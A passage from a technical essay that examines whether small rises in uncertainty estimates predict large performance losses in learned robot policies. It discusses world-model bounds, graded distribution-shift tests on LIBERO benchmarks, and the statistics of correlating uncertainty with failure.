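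Small errors in these tasks therefore tend to grow, but by much less than 5% at every step for 200 steps would imply. Each of Goyal's tests disturbed only one action, so the tests don't show how errors from successive decisions add up.

### What a world model can guarantee

A second line of theory relates return to uncertainty in an inequality. In *MOPO*, Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020) studied how to train a policy inside a world model learned from recorded data, without further trials in the real environment. They examined how far the policy's true return could fall below the world model's prediction.

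Let η(π) be the true return and η̂(π) the predicted one. Let V(s) be the true return the policy would collect from state s onwards. The effect of the model's error at one step is

G(s, a) = E_model[V(s′)] − E_true[V(s′)]

which is the average value of the next state according to the model, minus its average value in reality. One can turn the predicted return into the true return by replacing the model's transitions with real ones, one step at a time. The intermediate terms cancel, leaving

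η̂(π) − η(π) = γ Σₜ γᵗ E[G(sₜ, aₜ)]

with the average taken over the states and actions the policy meets inside the model.

The derivation then needs two assumptions. The estimate u(s, a) must be at least as large as the model's error at every state and action, and an error of a given size must change the value of the next state by at most c times that size. The absolute value of G is then at most c · u, so

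η(π) ≥ η̂(π) − λ Σₜ γᵗ E[u(sₜ, aₜ)], where λ = γc

True return is thus at least the predicted return minus a multiple of the accumulated uncertainty.

The multiple can be large. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, so no return can exceed 100. If the model's error is measured by the largest difference between an event's probability under the model and its real probability, then c is 100 and λ is 99. With u at 0.001 on every step, the true return can fall short of the prediction by at most 9.9. The limit rises to 49.5 when u is 0.005 and to 99 when u is 0.01, so an error of 1% per step removes almost the whole guarantee.

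With u at 0.01 and a predicted return of 99, the inequality guarantees only that the true return is at least 0, but the true return could still be 99. The uncertainty estimate u may be much larger than the model's actual error. G can also be positive at one step and negative at another, so that the errors cancel. The same derivation gives an upper limit, η̂(π) + λ Σₜ γᵗ E[u(sₜ, aₜ)], so when uncertainty is high, the policy could also do better than the model predicts.

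If its assumptions hold, the inequality implies that a large shortfall requires high accumulated uncertainty. It does not imply the converse, that high uncertainty brings a large loss, which the claim requires. One of the experiments shows that leaving the training data can improve performance. Yu and colleagues took recordings of a simulated cheetah trained to run, rescored them with a reward for jumping while running, and trained a policy on the rescored data. The policy earned an average return of 4,017, against 1,809 for the best recorded episode.

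The assumption that u is never smaller than the model's error is also hard to meet. For u, Yu and colleagues used the largest standard deviation that any ensemble member predicted for the next state, and acknowledged that this has no theoretical guarantee. Each member's predicted standard deviation includes aleatoric uncertainty, so the estimate can be high even where data is plentiful, if outcomes there are random. Engineers would have to test whether their own estimate bounds the error.

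A related bound helps explain why uncertainty might matter more over a whole episode than at one moment. Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2026) discuss a version in *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* in which a model error at one step counts again at every later step. With equal errors and no discounting, the total over T steps grows roughly as T²/2, which is again quadratic in episode length. Frauenknecht and colleagues stop a simulated run if the uncertainty at a single step is too high or if small uncertainties add up past a second limit. An alarm that checks only the current value could miss that accumulation. They treat epistemic uncertainty as a good indicator of model error only when the model is flexible enough to represent the environment.

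### When the world changes

The *MOPO* bound concerns an environment whose dynamics stay the same. Iten, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics*, consider dynamics that change from one episode to the next, as when a motor wears out. For a Gaussian-process model, their bound has the form

|J(π, f) − J(π, μ)| ≤ λ Σ(π) + B

J is a return here, not a cost as in the imitation bound. The current dynamics are f, the model's average prediction is μ, and Σ(π) is the model's standard deviation summed along an episode. The factor λ grows with the episode's length and the largest possible reward. The last term, B, accounts for drift and grows with the square of the episode's length and with the total change in the dynamics over the episodes that supplied the model's data.

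The standard deviation depends on where the robot has collected data but not on when. If the arm has a year of data from every mug position, Σ(π) will be small even if the motor has since lost a third of its torque. B is the same for every policy, so the arm can't reduce it by keeping to familiar positions. Performance could then fall a long way with little or no rise in uncertainty. A plot of success against uncertainty would show a steep drop, and an engineer might take it as confirmation of the claim even though the uncertainty estimate didn't reflect the cause of the drop.

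Discarding old data reduces the drift term but increases the uncertainty term, because less data remains. Iten and colleagues tested this on a simulated pendulum whose maximum control input fell rapidly at one point. A learner that kept all its past data stayed biased towards the old dynamics and failed to adapt. Two other learners recovered. One periodically emptied its data store, and the other kept only recent episodes.

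### Tolerances, ceilings and combined faults

Pass-or-fail tasks can turn a gradual increase in error into an abrupt loss. Suppose the gripper holds the mug if it closes within 1 cm of the right point, and individual grasps vary around an average error with a standard deviation of 0.1 cm. When the average error is 0.8 cm, 98% of grasps succeed. At 1.0 cm, half succeed, and at 1.2 cm only 2% do. The 50% rise in average error lowers the success rate by 96 points, whereas the same relative rise in the failure rate per step could lower it by at most about 15 points through independent compounding.

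The drop is this steep only if the policy is already working close to its limit and its errors vary little between grasps. If the average error rises by half from 0.2 to 0.3 cm, almost every grasp still succeeds. If the errors had a standard deviation of 0.5 cm, a rise in the average from 0.8 to 1.2 cm would lower success only from 66% to 34%.

If errors grow during a task, an arm can tolerate even less error at the start. Among four tasks from the robomimic benchmark, Goyal found that errors on demonstrated states had the highest median growth rate in tool hanging, which requires a precise insertion. The rate was 0.026 per step, compared with 0.009 for picking up a can. Over 24 steps, these rates would multiply an error by 1.9 and 1.2, respectively. At the higher rate, an arm that must finish within 1 cm of its target can start no more than 0.54 cm off. Goyal cautions that the medians do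 not establish that harder tasks cause faster growth.

An upper limit on the uncertainty estimate can make a gradual loss look steep, and it also limits ρ. If the estimate can't exceed 1, and familiar values have a median of 0.5 and a 99th percentile of 0.9, ρ can't exceed 1.25. Every unfamiliar situation with an estimate above the familiar range, from a mug slightly out of place to an empty table, would then count as a small rise. The claim would appear to hold whenever those situations caused large losses on average.

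Faults can also do more damage together than their separate effects suggest. In *Breaking the Epistemic Trap*, Banerjee and Goan (2026) trained a policy to make a simulated two-legged robot walk, then hid some of the sensor readings, changed the robot's dynamics, or did both. In one severe case, the missing readings alone reduced performance by 19% and the changed dynamics alone by 27%. Together they reduced it by 77%, compared with 46% if the separate losses are added or 41% if they are compounded (1 − 0.81 × 0.73).

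A small rise in uncertainty is more likely to accompany a large performance loss when a robot has both missing sensor readings and a delay between command and movement. A robot with missing readings can partly work out its position from how it responds to recent commands, but the delay makes those responses misleading. An uncertainty estimate that adds the separate effects of the two problems could rise moderately while performance collapses.

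However, large interactions were uncommon. In about 13% of the 120 configurations, the loss exceeded the additive prediction by at least 5% of baseline performance. The share was about 23% with delayed actions and 9% without. In the worst configuration, the excess was 52% of baseline.

Banerjee and Goan also computed an uncertainty score, which averaged 0.036 in normal conditions, 0.089 with hidden readings, 0.332 with delayed actions and 0.496 with both. If these averages describe the same case as the losses above, adding hidden readings to the delay raised the score by 49% and the loss from 27% to 77%. The loss rose steeply relative to the score, but the combined score was far above the 95th percentile of scores in normal conditions, which was about 0.15. The average score with hidden readings alone was below that percentile, even though the robot had lost 19% of its performance.

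The order of the four averages is weak evidence that the score measures uncertainty, because the experimenters built the known faults into it. A one-step delay adds 0.3 regardless of prediction error. The rest comes from the share of hidden readings and from the error of an ensemble that predicts the robot's movement. The error term is capped at five standard deviations above its normal average. In a representative run, the score spiked to 1.376 before the robot's speed collapsed, but the delay might not be known when a robot is in use.

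### What keeps the relation flat

Many errors are recoverable. Suppose the arm makes a mistake at 1% of its steps but corrects nine out of ten before they matter. The rate of uncorrected mistakes is then 0.1%, and the arm completes 82% of its 200-step episodes, compared with 13% if it corrected none.

Ross and colleagues prove a corresponding bound for imitation learning:

J(π) ≤ J(π\*) + kTε

Here k is the most that a single wrong action can add to the cost of the episode if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. If the demonstrator can always recover within a few steps, k stays small and the loss grows in proportion to T instead of T². With k = 3, T = 200 and ε = 0.005, the extra cost is at most 3, compared with at most 200 under the squared bound.

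In the squared bound, though, ε is the error rate in situations the demonstrator visits, while in the linear bound it is the error rate in situations the learned policy reaches. So the demonstrator must be able to rescue a badly placed gripper, and the policy must also have learned how. DAgger, the method Ross and colleagues introduce, addresses this by running the policy, asking the demonstrator for the right action in each situation the policy reaches, and retraining on the enlarged dataset.

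Feedback control can stop small errors from building up. Suppose a robot arm adds a new error of 0.05 cm at every step, and each correction leaves 90% of the existing deviation. The deviation settles at 0.5 cm, within a 1 cm tolerance, and a 20% rise in the new errors increases it only to 0.6 cm. If each step instead enlarges the existing deviation by 5%, the deviation exceeds 10 cm after 50 steps.

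Evidence that learned policies correct themselves in this way is mixed. When Goyal let the policy choose a new plan at every step, the gap between the disturbed and undisturbed runs often no longer clearly grew, but it rarely shrank. The task-specific policies were not trained to recover, and Goyal suggests that such training may be necessary.

Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) give a more favourable picture in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*. Robots often carry out several planned actions before observing again, and engineers commonly attribute the benefit to less compounding of errors. On four simulated and two real tasks, Zeng and colleagues found that the practice helped mainly by letting policies with a short memory copy demonstrators who relied on earlier events. Compounding also mattered, but less. Among policies given a long enough record of past observations, those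 that observed again at every step performed best.

These results are compatible because Goyal measured the distance between two runs and Zeng and colleagues measured task success. Two runs can stay apart and still both end with the mug on the plate. Feedback may therefore keep success high as uncertainty rises, but engineers have to check this for each policy.

Some novelty is irrelevant to the task. In the derivation by Yu and colleagues, a model error causes no loss if it leaves the value of the next state unchanged. A world model might predict the wrong image of a recoloured mug at all 200 steps, with u high and G zero each time. The bound would then allow a near-total loss even though the actual loss is zero.

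Novelty that is irrelevant to the task can also hide a steep relation between uncertainty and performance loss when results are averaged. Suppose half the episodes with ρ near 1.1 involve recoloured mugs and have a 90% success rate, while the other half involve displaced mugs and have a 10% success rate. The average success rate is 50%, which understates the loss from displacement.

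## Testing the relationship with graded shifts

To measure how steeply a particular robot's performance falls as its uncertainty rises, an engineer can run the same policy under increasingly strong shifts and record the uncertainty estimate and the outcome each time. The steps are not difficult, but several shortcuts can make the relation look steep when it isn't.

### The procedure

The policy and the estimator stay fixed throughout. The evaluators first run held-out episodes with the mug in positions drawn like the training data, which gives them the median m and the 99th percentile q that define ρ. They have to summarise these familiar episodes in the same way as the shifted ones. For example, if they score each shifted episode by its highest value over 200 steps, they have to take q from the maxima of familiar episodes. If they took q from single time steps instead, and the steps were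 independent, 87% of familiar episodes would contain at least one value above q, so almost everything would count as a rise.

Next, the evaluators should choose several kinds of shift, each at several strengths, including some that probably do no harm, such as the recoloured mug. Most strengths should put ρ a little above 1, because the claim is about small rises in uncertainty. The evaluators can find these strengths quickly when the estimator needs only a starting image. They can place the mug at twenty distances, compute the estimate for each, and run full episodes only at distances where ρ lies between, say, 0.5 and 3. Choosing strengths by their uncertainty is fair as long as nobody has seen the outcomes.

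At each shift strength, the policy then runs several times from each scene in a fixed set. The repeats separate chance failures from those caused by the starting position. With 100 episodes at one strength, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of 5 percentage points, so detecting smaller losses requires more episodes.

The evaluators have to measure uncertainty before the failure is visible. *Adaptive Action Horizon Selection via Flow-Field Uncertainty* (Ben-Ami, Netzer and colleagues, 2026) reports higher uncertainty in the later stages of failed episodes than in successful ones on ten long simulated tasks. An arm that has already knocked the mug over is in an unfamiliar situation, so a rise in uncertainty at that point may be a result of the failure. Failed attempts also tend to run until the time limit, so the maximum over a whole episode covers more steps and has more chances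 to be high. The evaluators can avoid both problems by recording the estimate for the starting image and the highest estimate over a fixed early window that ends before the gripper reaches the mug.

Finally, they plot success against ρ. The table below gives invented results for one arm running two estimators, A and B, side by side.

| Mug beyond the training area | Success | Median ρ, estimator A | Median ρ, estimator B |
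|---|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | 90% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 cm | 88% | 0.5 | 2 |
| 2 cm | 84% | 1.1 | 6 |
| 3 cm | 50% | 1.4 | 11 |
| 5 cm | 20% | 1.8 | 20 |
| 10 cm | 0% | 2.0 | 35 |

Both estimators put the positions in the same order, so each has a rank correlation of −1 with success. With A, success drops from 84% to 20% as ρ goes from 1.1 to 1.8, as the claim predicts. With B, the arm still succeeds 84% of the time at ρ = 6. How steeply success falls as ρ rises therefore depends on the policy, the shift and the estimator together. The evaluators should also plot success against the distance in centimetres, to see whether the arm fails abruptly or the estimate levels off, as A's does beyond 5 cm.

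### Why each source of shift needs its own curve

Wibowo and colleagues argue, partly on empirical grounds, that claims of robustness should be limited to the shifts that evaluators have tested. In their grid-world experiments with three standard learning algorithms, and in the published benchmarks they reviewed, the ranking of methods depended on which of the five factors of an interaction changed, and no method was best for every factor.

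Another reason is that the source of the shift determines whether and when an uncertainty estimate can rise.

| What changes | Mug example | Earliest moment the estimate can rise |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Mug outside the usual area | First image |
| Observation | Knocked camera | First image |
| Policy implementation | Network runs at lower numerical precision | First decision, if the estimator uses the altered computations |
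| Dynamics | Mug full of water | After the gripper touches the mug |
| Reward | Spilling now counts as failure | Never, if the estimator doesn't use rewards |

In the last row, the arm receives the same images and makes the same movements as before, but its success rate could fall by half with ρ unchanged. If evaluators pooled these episodes with those in which the mug was displaced, the average curve would fit neither type of episode.

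Two shifts can also hide each other. Wibowo and colleagues describe an agent that starts on the left with probability 0.7 and has a camera that shows the true side. Later it starts on the left with probability 0.3, and its camera is mirrored, so it still observes "left" 70% of the time. An estimator that uses only observations cannot detect the changes until the agent moves and the camera shows the motion reversed.

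Published work covers the five sources unevenly. None of the studies in Wibowo and colleagues' review tested a change in the observation mechanism or the policy implementation. The robot experiments below do vary observations and starting states, but they don't change the reward or how objects or motors respond.

### Object displacement in LIBERO-Pro

Older work often compared only two conditions. *Model-Value Inconsistency as a Signal for Epistemic Uncertainty* (Filos, Vértes and colleagues, 2021) compared the value predictions one agent made by looking different numbers of steps ahead with its learned model. On Procgen, a set of video games with program-generated levels, these predictions disagreed more on levels the agent had not trained on. Because there were only two conditions, this result gives evidence about the direction of the relationship but not its steepness.

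Ben-Ami and colleagues came closest to testing steepness. They used π0.5, a generalist robot policy from Physical Intelligence, on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of household tasks with written instructions. A version called LIBERO-Pro moves objects away from their usual positions. They ran ten pick-and-place tasks at four levels of displacement, with the robot executing ten planned actions before observing the scene again.

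| Displacement level | Success rate | Points lost since the level above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.6% | – |
| x0.1 | 89.8% | 9.8 |
| x0.2 | 54.7% | 35.1 |
| x0.3 | 34.0% | 20.7 |
| x0.4 | 10.2% | 23.8 |

Mean uncertainty rose at every level. Ben-Ami and colleagues discuss this trend by going directly from 99.6% to 54.7%, and omitting the x0.1 level makes the decline look more sudden than it was. Performance fell by about 10 points at the smallest displacement, and the largest single drop came between x0.1 and x0.2.

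Whether this supports the claim depends on where the familiar range ends. If mean uncertainty at x0.1 was already just above the range, a small rise went with a modest loss of 10 points. If it stayed inside the range until about x0.2, a small rise went with a loss of 45 points. The published result is compatible with both readings, because Ben-Ami and colleagues don't report how widely the estimate varies among familiar episodes. They plot a 95% confidence interval around the mean at each level, but that shows only how precisely they know the mean.

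The size of the rise also depends on where Ben-Ami and colleagues compute their score, which can be at any point between the starting noise and the finished action. Uncertainty separated the displacement levels most strongly halfway through and less strongly near the finished action. The success rates are the same wherever the score is computed, so the curve of success against uncertainty is flatter at the halfway point. Absolute scores from different points can't be compared directly, because the formula multiplies the score by a factor that is 45 times larger halfway through than at the 90% point they used for control.

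It is also doubtful that the score measures epistemic uncertainty. The score is the variance that a single policy implies for the finished action, given the partly formed action and the observation. If demonstrators grasp a mug at slightly different points, a policy trained on unlimited data would still have some of this variance. Ben-Ami and colleagues call the score predictive uncertainty. It does leave out part of the aleatoric spread. In a task with two moka pots, where the robot may take either pot first, the entropy of 20 sampled action plans was much higher than in other tasks, while the score was only slightly higher. But the variation that remains within the chosen plan can still be epistemic or aleatoric.

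A score of this kind may rise away from the training data anyway. Keller and colleagues suggest that a policy has to extrapolate where it has no demonstrations, and that its actions may spread more widely there. In their experiments, when seven of ten tasks had no demonstrations, the entropy of one policy's sampled actions had a rank correlation of 0.64 with the lack of demonstrations. When every task had a few, the correlation was 0.21, compared with 0.82 for velocity-field disagreement. Ben-Ami and colleagues report an average correlation of 0.88 between their score and a similar entropy. Their score might therefore track large gaps in the data but miss smaller ones, which matters because the claim is about small rises.

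The score was meant to set how soon the robot should look again and make a new plan. Using it this way raised success by 0.5 to 3.1 points, depending on the displacement, but most of the loss remained.

### Velocity-field disagreement across tasks

Römer and colleagues compared two policies trained on the same data, so their score more plausibly measures epistemic uncertainty. They tested it on the ten longest LIBERO tasks. They first trained the policies on 1,437 demonstrations of three of these tasks and 30 others. Training on the 30 others alone had produced no successes on the ten target tasks, so they added the three to make the policies competent at some tasks but not others.

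They then ran 15 rounds of further training with five randomly chosen demonstrations per round. In each round they computed the disagreement for starting images, averaged it by task, and compared the ten averages with success rates from 30 episodes per task. They repeated this with three training seeds and three policy designs.

The average rank correlation between uncertainty and success, with the sign reversed so that positive values mean lower success at higher uncertainty, was 0.71 for SmolVLA (550 million parameters), 0.53 for X-VLA (900 million) and 0.44 for FastWAM (6 billion). The best competing score for all three models was an entropy computed from the spread of the two policies' actions, with correlations of 0.62, 0.48 and 0.27. For SmolVLA, Römer and colleagues also tried the entropy and perplexity of the language model inside the policy, which measure how well it predicts the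 next word. These two measures had correlations of 0.10 and −0.04, so they were almost useless for predicting which tasks the robot would fail.

The direction of the relation therefore held for all three policies, though much less clearly for FastWAM, whose correlation also varied most between seeds.

A smaller experiment comes closer to a graded shift. Römer and colleagues rewrote each instruction in four increasingly different ways, so that "put both moka pots on the stove" eventually became "move the two moka pots onto the cooktop". Of the scores they tried, velocity-field disagreement was the one where success fell most consistently as the score rose. But they normalised the scores to plot them together, which removes the information needed to measure how steeply success fell. A score that doubled and a score that rose by 2% could have the same normalised curve.

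They also tested whether the score could detect failures in individual episodes. On LIBERO-Plus, which perturbs the tasks in seven ways, they set alarm thresholds using successful runs under familiar conditions and recorded 1,800 new episodes. Balanced accuracy was 0.79, compared with 0.73 on a real arm with unfamiliar objects in the background and 0.64 on Push-T, a simulated pushing task without any shift. Averaged over the three settings, balanced accuracy was 0.72, and the score raised no alarm in 81% of successful episodes, against 58% and 54% for two detectors of unfamiliar observations. These averages imply that the score caught about 63% of failures, which is useful but far from reliable. Because the alarm treats all values above the threshold alike, the test shows how well the score separates failures from successes, but not how large the rises were.

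The same perturbations can reduce one policy's performance far more than another's. Before any perturbation, SmolVLA succeeded in 79% of episodes in Römer and colleagues' tests, and π0.5 succeeded in 97% in Ben-Ami and colleagues' tests. The sets of tasks may not match exactly, but the gaps between the policies are large.

| LIBERO-Plus perturbation | SmolVLA success | π0.5 success |
|---|---|---|
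| Reworded instruction | 6% | 85% |
| Camera viewpoint | 34% | 61% |
| Sensor noise | 37% | 86% |
| Robot's starting pose | 39% | 83% |
| Background | 55% | 97% |
| Lighting | 60% | 96% |
| Object layout | 64% | 85% |

Rewording reduced SmolVLA's performance from 79% to 6% but π0.5's only from 97% to 85%. An engineer who measured the performance loss from a shift on one policy would have little idea of the loss on the other, so each policy needs its own graded test.

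### What the task averages reward

Keller and colleagues repeated the SmolVLA experiment with three new seeds and added two versions of their kernel-variance score. One is computed from the policy's image and language features, and the other from the part that generates actions. They evaluated each policy before the extra demonstrations and after ten rounds of random ones, running three episodes from each of 50 starting states per task. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over seeds of the rank correlations across tasks, again with the sign reversed.

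| Score | Policies needed | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel variance, image and language features | 1 | 0.77 ± 0.08 |
| Kernel variance, action generator | 1 | 0.75 ± 0.17 |
| Velocity-field disagreement | 2 | 0.75 ± 0.12 |
| Entropy from two policies' actions | 2 | 0.66 ± 0.19 |
| Entropy of one policy's sampled actions | 1 | 0.43 ± 0.16 |
| Language-model entropy | 1 | −0.09 ± 0.19 |
| Language-model perplexity | 1 | −0.14 ± 0.25 |
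| Number of demonstrations, for reference | – | 0.82 ± 0.18 |

The score in the last row uses only demonstration counts and is not an uncertainty estimate, yet it did at least as well as every learned score. Before the extra demonstrations were added, seven of the ten tasks had no demonstrations and the policy almost always failed them, while it succeeded in 70% to 88% of episodes on the other three. At that stage, the count-based score had a rank correlation of 0.94 with failure and a linear correlation of 0.997. Among the nine learned scores, those that best matched the demonstration count also best matched success.

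Keller and colleagues conclude that a score does well under the protocol mainly by recognising which tasks have more demonstrations. This ability is useful, since nobody will have such counts for a new scene, but it concerns large gaps in the data. Once the ten rounds had partly filled these gaps, the correlations for the kernel scores and velocity-field disagreement fell from 0.83–0.86 to 0.64–0.69.

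Within a task, the scores were close to chance at predicting failure. After ten rounds, the AUROC was 0.61 for the action-generator kernel score, 0.57 for the image-and-language kernel score and 0.55 for velocity-field disagreement. This is partly because the benchmark's starting states differ little within a task. About 44% of the variation in outcomes was between repeated runs of the same policy from the same starting state, which no score computed beforehand could predict. But this noise was not the only problem, because the image-and-language kernel score and velocity-field disagreement also picked out different episodes as risky. Their rank correlation was 0.59 over all starting states but only about 0.25 within tasks.

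### Detecting a perturbation and losing success

To create differences within tasks, Keller and colleagues trained new SmolVLA policies on all 379 demonstrations for the ten tasks and then perturbed the inputs. They used 20 families of perturbation, about half of them at two strengths, including paraphrases, dimmer light, image noise, a bumped camera, a partly hidden target and a displaced target. For each perturbation, they used AUROC to measure how well a score separated perturbed starting observations from clean ones, and they measured how much the policy's success rate fell from the same starting states.

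Perturbations that the kernel scores and velocity-field disagreement detected more easily also tended to reduce success more, with rank correlations of 0.75 to 0.79. This is better evidence about the direction of the relationship than the task averages, because moving the camera does not change the number of demonstrations for a task. Keller and colleagues caution that the relationship is specific to the perturbations they selected.

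A high AUROC doesn't show that the relationship is steep, though, because AUROC can't exceed 1. If uncertainty estimates are normally distributed with the same spread before and after a perturbation, a rise of 4 standard deviations and one of 40 both give an AUROC of about 1.00. The action-generator kernel score detected a blacked-out wrist camera, a strong paraphrase and replaced object names with AUROCs of 1.00, 1.00 and 0.99. Success fell from 79% on clean inputs to 0%, 13% and 27%, respectively. Some other perturbations that the score detected almost perfectly reduced success by less than 20 points, while scene changes that it detected only moderately well reduced success by about 40.

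The same score can also be more sensitive to one source of shift than another, whichever matters more to the task. A single typo in a word that didn't name an object was easier to detect (AUROC 0.97) than a target displaced by 10 cm (0.82). The typo was also easier to detect with the other kernel score and with velocity-field disagreement. For the mug arm, a limit on ρ that suits misspelt instructions might therefore be too high for displaced mugs.

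Image noise is the clearest case of a raised score without an observed loss. Keller and colleagues attached separate kernel scores to each input, and mild noise on both cameras gave an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.83 for the wrist-camera scores. The policy succeeded as often as before, so monitoring only those scores would have raised needless alarms. The scores for the whole policy hardly responded (AUROC 0.58 to 0.59), so in this case the policy's later processing seems to have removed most of a difference that didn't affect success.

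The scores also ranked failures within a task better when perturbations were included. The AUROC was 0.76 and 0.79 for the kernel scores and 0.75 for velocity-field disagreement, up from values near 0.6 or below on the standard starting states. These figures pool different perturbations, so a score could do well by tracking the type of perturbation, even if it didn't predict which individual episodes would fail. Keller and colleagues scored the observations before execution. In separate tests with changes in the middle of an episode, they measured only whether the score rose in the next 50 steps, and they note that this doesn't establish a warning before failure.

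### Which parts of the claim these experiments test

The experiments best test the direction of the relationship, since uncertainty and failure rose together across tasks, displacement levels and most perturbations. The failure alarms and the rankings within tasks test how reliably uncertainty predicts failure, and the results are moderate at best. The experiments partly test whether the relationship holds more generally, using several policies and changes to starting states, images and instructions.

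Only the LIBERO-Pro experiment tests steepness, and it lacks the familiar range needed to tell a small rise from a large one. The missing measurement would be fairly easy to make. Somebody could rerun those ten tasks with several displacements below x0.2, score them with both an ensemble and a single policy, and report each rise as ρ.

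## How much correlation across algorithms counts as validation

Researchers often support an uncertainty estimate with a single correlation between uncertainty and performance, but the meaning of that correlation depends on what each point in the plot represents. If each point is one algorithm's average uncertainty and average loss under some shift, a strong correlation means that algorithms with higher uncertainty tend to lose more performance. An engineer could use that to choose an algorithm for a robot arm. An operator who has to know when to stop the arm needs a strong correlation across episodes of a single policy, which means that uncertainty is higher in the episodes that fail.

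Rises in uncertainty can correlate strongly with performance loss across algorithms but not across the episodes of each algorithm. In the invented results below, five algorithms each run 100 episodes under the same shift. The evaluators split each algorithm's episodes into the 50 with lower ρ (the rise in uncertainty relative to the in-distribution range) and the 50 with higher ρ.

| Algorithm | Mean ρ | Failures in the lower-ρ half | Failures in the higher-ρ half | Failure rate |
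|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 5 | 5 | 10% |
| B | 1.0 | 10 | 10 | 20% |
| C | 1.3 | 15 | 15 | 30% |
| D | 1.6 | 25 | 25 | 50% |
| E | 2.0 | 40 | 40 | 80% |

Across the algorithms, mean ρ and failure rate have a rank correlation of 1.00. Their Pearson correlation, which measures how closely points follow a straight line, is 0.99. But stopping the higher-ρ half of algorithm D's episodes would prevent 25 failures and interrupt 25 successes, which is no better than stopping half of them at random.

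Pooling all 500 episodes would hide the problem. If the algorithms' ranges of ρ don't overlap and ρ is unrelated to failure within each algorithm, the pooled AUROC is 0.79, even though it is 0.50 for each algorithm. Conversely, if uncertainty rises before each algorithm's own failures but all the algorithms fail equally often, the estimate could predict failures very well with no correlation across algorithms.

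### Five algorithms are very few

Training and testing each algorithm is expensive, so comparisons may include only a handful. Fisher's method gives an approximate confidence interval for a Pearson correlation r from n independent points. It converts r to

z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3). For r = 0.90 and five algorithms, z is 1.47 and the standard error is 0.71. The 95% interval for z runs from 0.09 to 2.86, which converts back to correlations from 0.09 to 0.99. The true relation could therefore be almost absent or almost perfect. With ten algorithms, the interval would be 0.62 to 0.98. For the lower limit to pass 0.7, the evaluators would need 14 algorithms, and for it to pass 0.8 they would need 31.

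The result is similar for rank correlation. Five algorithms can be ordered in 120 ways. A rank correlation of 0.90 means that only two neighbours have swapped places. There are four such orders and one perfect order, so a random order has a 5 in 120 chance of reaching at least 0.90. Including equally strong negative correlations gives a two-sided p-value of 10/120, or 0.083. With five algorithms, only a perfect order, with a p-value of 0.017, would pass the usual 0.05 limit, and with four, even a perfect order would not pass.

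These p-values apply to one uncertainty score that the researchers chose in advance. If they tried ten independent, useless scores on the same five algorithms, there would be about a 35% chance that at least one reached a correlation of 0.90 in the expected direction.

The calculations also treat the algorithms as independent, but algorithms that share code, training data or an architecture are not independent. Suppose three variants of one design have ρ of 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 and lose 12, 10 and 8 points of success, while two variants of another design have ρ of 2.0 and 2.1 and lose 62 and 60 points. The Pearson correlation is 0.98, although within each design the variants with higher uncertainty lose less. The correlation reflects a single difference between two designs, which is weak evidence because a straight line fits any two points.

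*The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) gives a real example using TD-MPC2, a reinforcement learning method that learns a world model and plans with it. The method's developers released networks of five sizes, all trained by the same recipe. Vakalis tested them on a task in which a simulated cheetah has to run, and measured how far each model's predictions of task-relevant quantities were from what happened in the simulator after the same actions. Across the five models, this error had a rank correlation of −0.90 with return. The largest model had the highest error, and its return collapsed.

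The published 95% interval is −0.90 to −0.70, which looks much more precise than five points allow. It comes from what Vakalis calls an anchor bootstrap. Resampling the models themselves would often leave out one of the two that are out of order and give a correlation of −1.00. Because the interval stops at −0.90, it presumably covers measurement noise for these five models, not how much the correlation would vary with other models. Vakalis calls the result "correlational evidence only" and notes that the five sizes are dependent.

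The result also concerns model error, so it tests the claim about uncertainty only indirectly. Computing the error requires the true outcome, so a robot couldn't use it as a warning. Even a perfect correlation would show only that returns fall as the world model gets worse. A separate test would have to show that an uncertainty estimate rises with the error.

### Harsher shifts raise uncertainty and loss together

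A correlation pooled across shift strengths can be high even if the uncertainty estimate does not help predict failure at any given strength. For example, moving the mug further from the training area both raises uncertainty and lowers success, so the two correlate through distance alone.

A partial correlation measures what remains after removing the linear effect of shift strength:

r(u, L | s) = [r(u, L) − r(u, s) · r(L, s)] / √{[1 − r(u, s)²] · [1 − r(L, s)²]}

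Suppose the uncertainty estimate and the performance loss each have a correlation of 0.90 with the strength of the shift. If shift strength were their only connection, they would still have a correlation of 0.81 with each other. An impressive-looking pooled correlation of 0.85 would leave a partial correlation of only 0.21 after controlling for shift strength.

An uncertainty estimate that tracks only the strength of the shift could still be useful, because the operator doesn't know how far the mug has moved. But it would help only where performance loss rises with that distance, and it couldn't show which of two episodes at the same distance was about to fail.

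Evaluators should therefore compare every uncertainty score with predictors they already have without computing any uncertainty. For different shift strengths, the obvious predictor is the strength itself. For different tasks, it is the number of demonstrations, which correlated with failure at least as well as any learned score in the robot experiments by Keller and colleagues. For different algorithms, it is the success rate under familiar conditions. An algorithm that learned the original task poorly may have both more ensemble disagreement and less margin to lose, but engineers would already know from its success rate that it was worse.

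Vakalis made one such comparison. Accuracy at predicting rewards was nearly the same for all five TD-MPC2 models, and controlling for it left a partial rank correlation of −0.89 between model error and return. Adding one control effectively reduces the sample size by one, so the standard error in Fisher's method is 1/√(n − 4), which is 1 for five models. The approximate confidence interval runs from −1.00 to 0.49, so five models are too few to show that the relation holds after controlling for reward accuracy.

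Evaluators should also report a within-level correlation. To compute it, they hold the policy, task and shift strength fixed, correlate uncertainty with outcome across episodes, and average the correlations over the shift levels. In the invented table at the start of this section, the within-level correlation would be zero. A low value doesn't always mean the uncertainty estimate is poor, because some episodes fail by chance.

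None of these correlations measures how steeply performance falls. The slope of the best-fitting line is

slope = r × (standard deviation of loss) / (standard deviation of ρ)

If r is 0.90 and ρ has a standard deviation of 0.3, the fitted line rises by 9 points of lost success per unit of ρ when the standard deviation of the losses is 3 points, and by 90 points when it is 30.

Pearson correlation can even be lower for the steeper relation. If ρ is spread evenly over a range and a policy always succeeds in the lower half and always fails in the upper half, the correlation between ρ and failure is 0.87. If the success rate instead falls steadily by a total of one percentage point across the range, its correlation with ρ has a magnitude of 1.00. Selecting the result with the stronger correlation would favor the second, which contradicts the claim that small rises in uncertainty predict large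 performance loss. A study of steepness should therefore report the slope and its confidence interval just above ρ = 1.

### Predicting error from disagreement between classifiers

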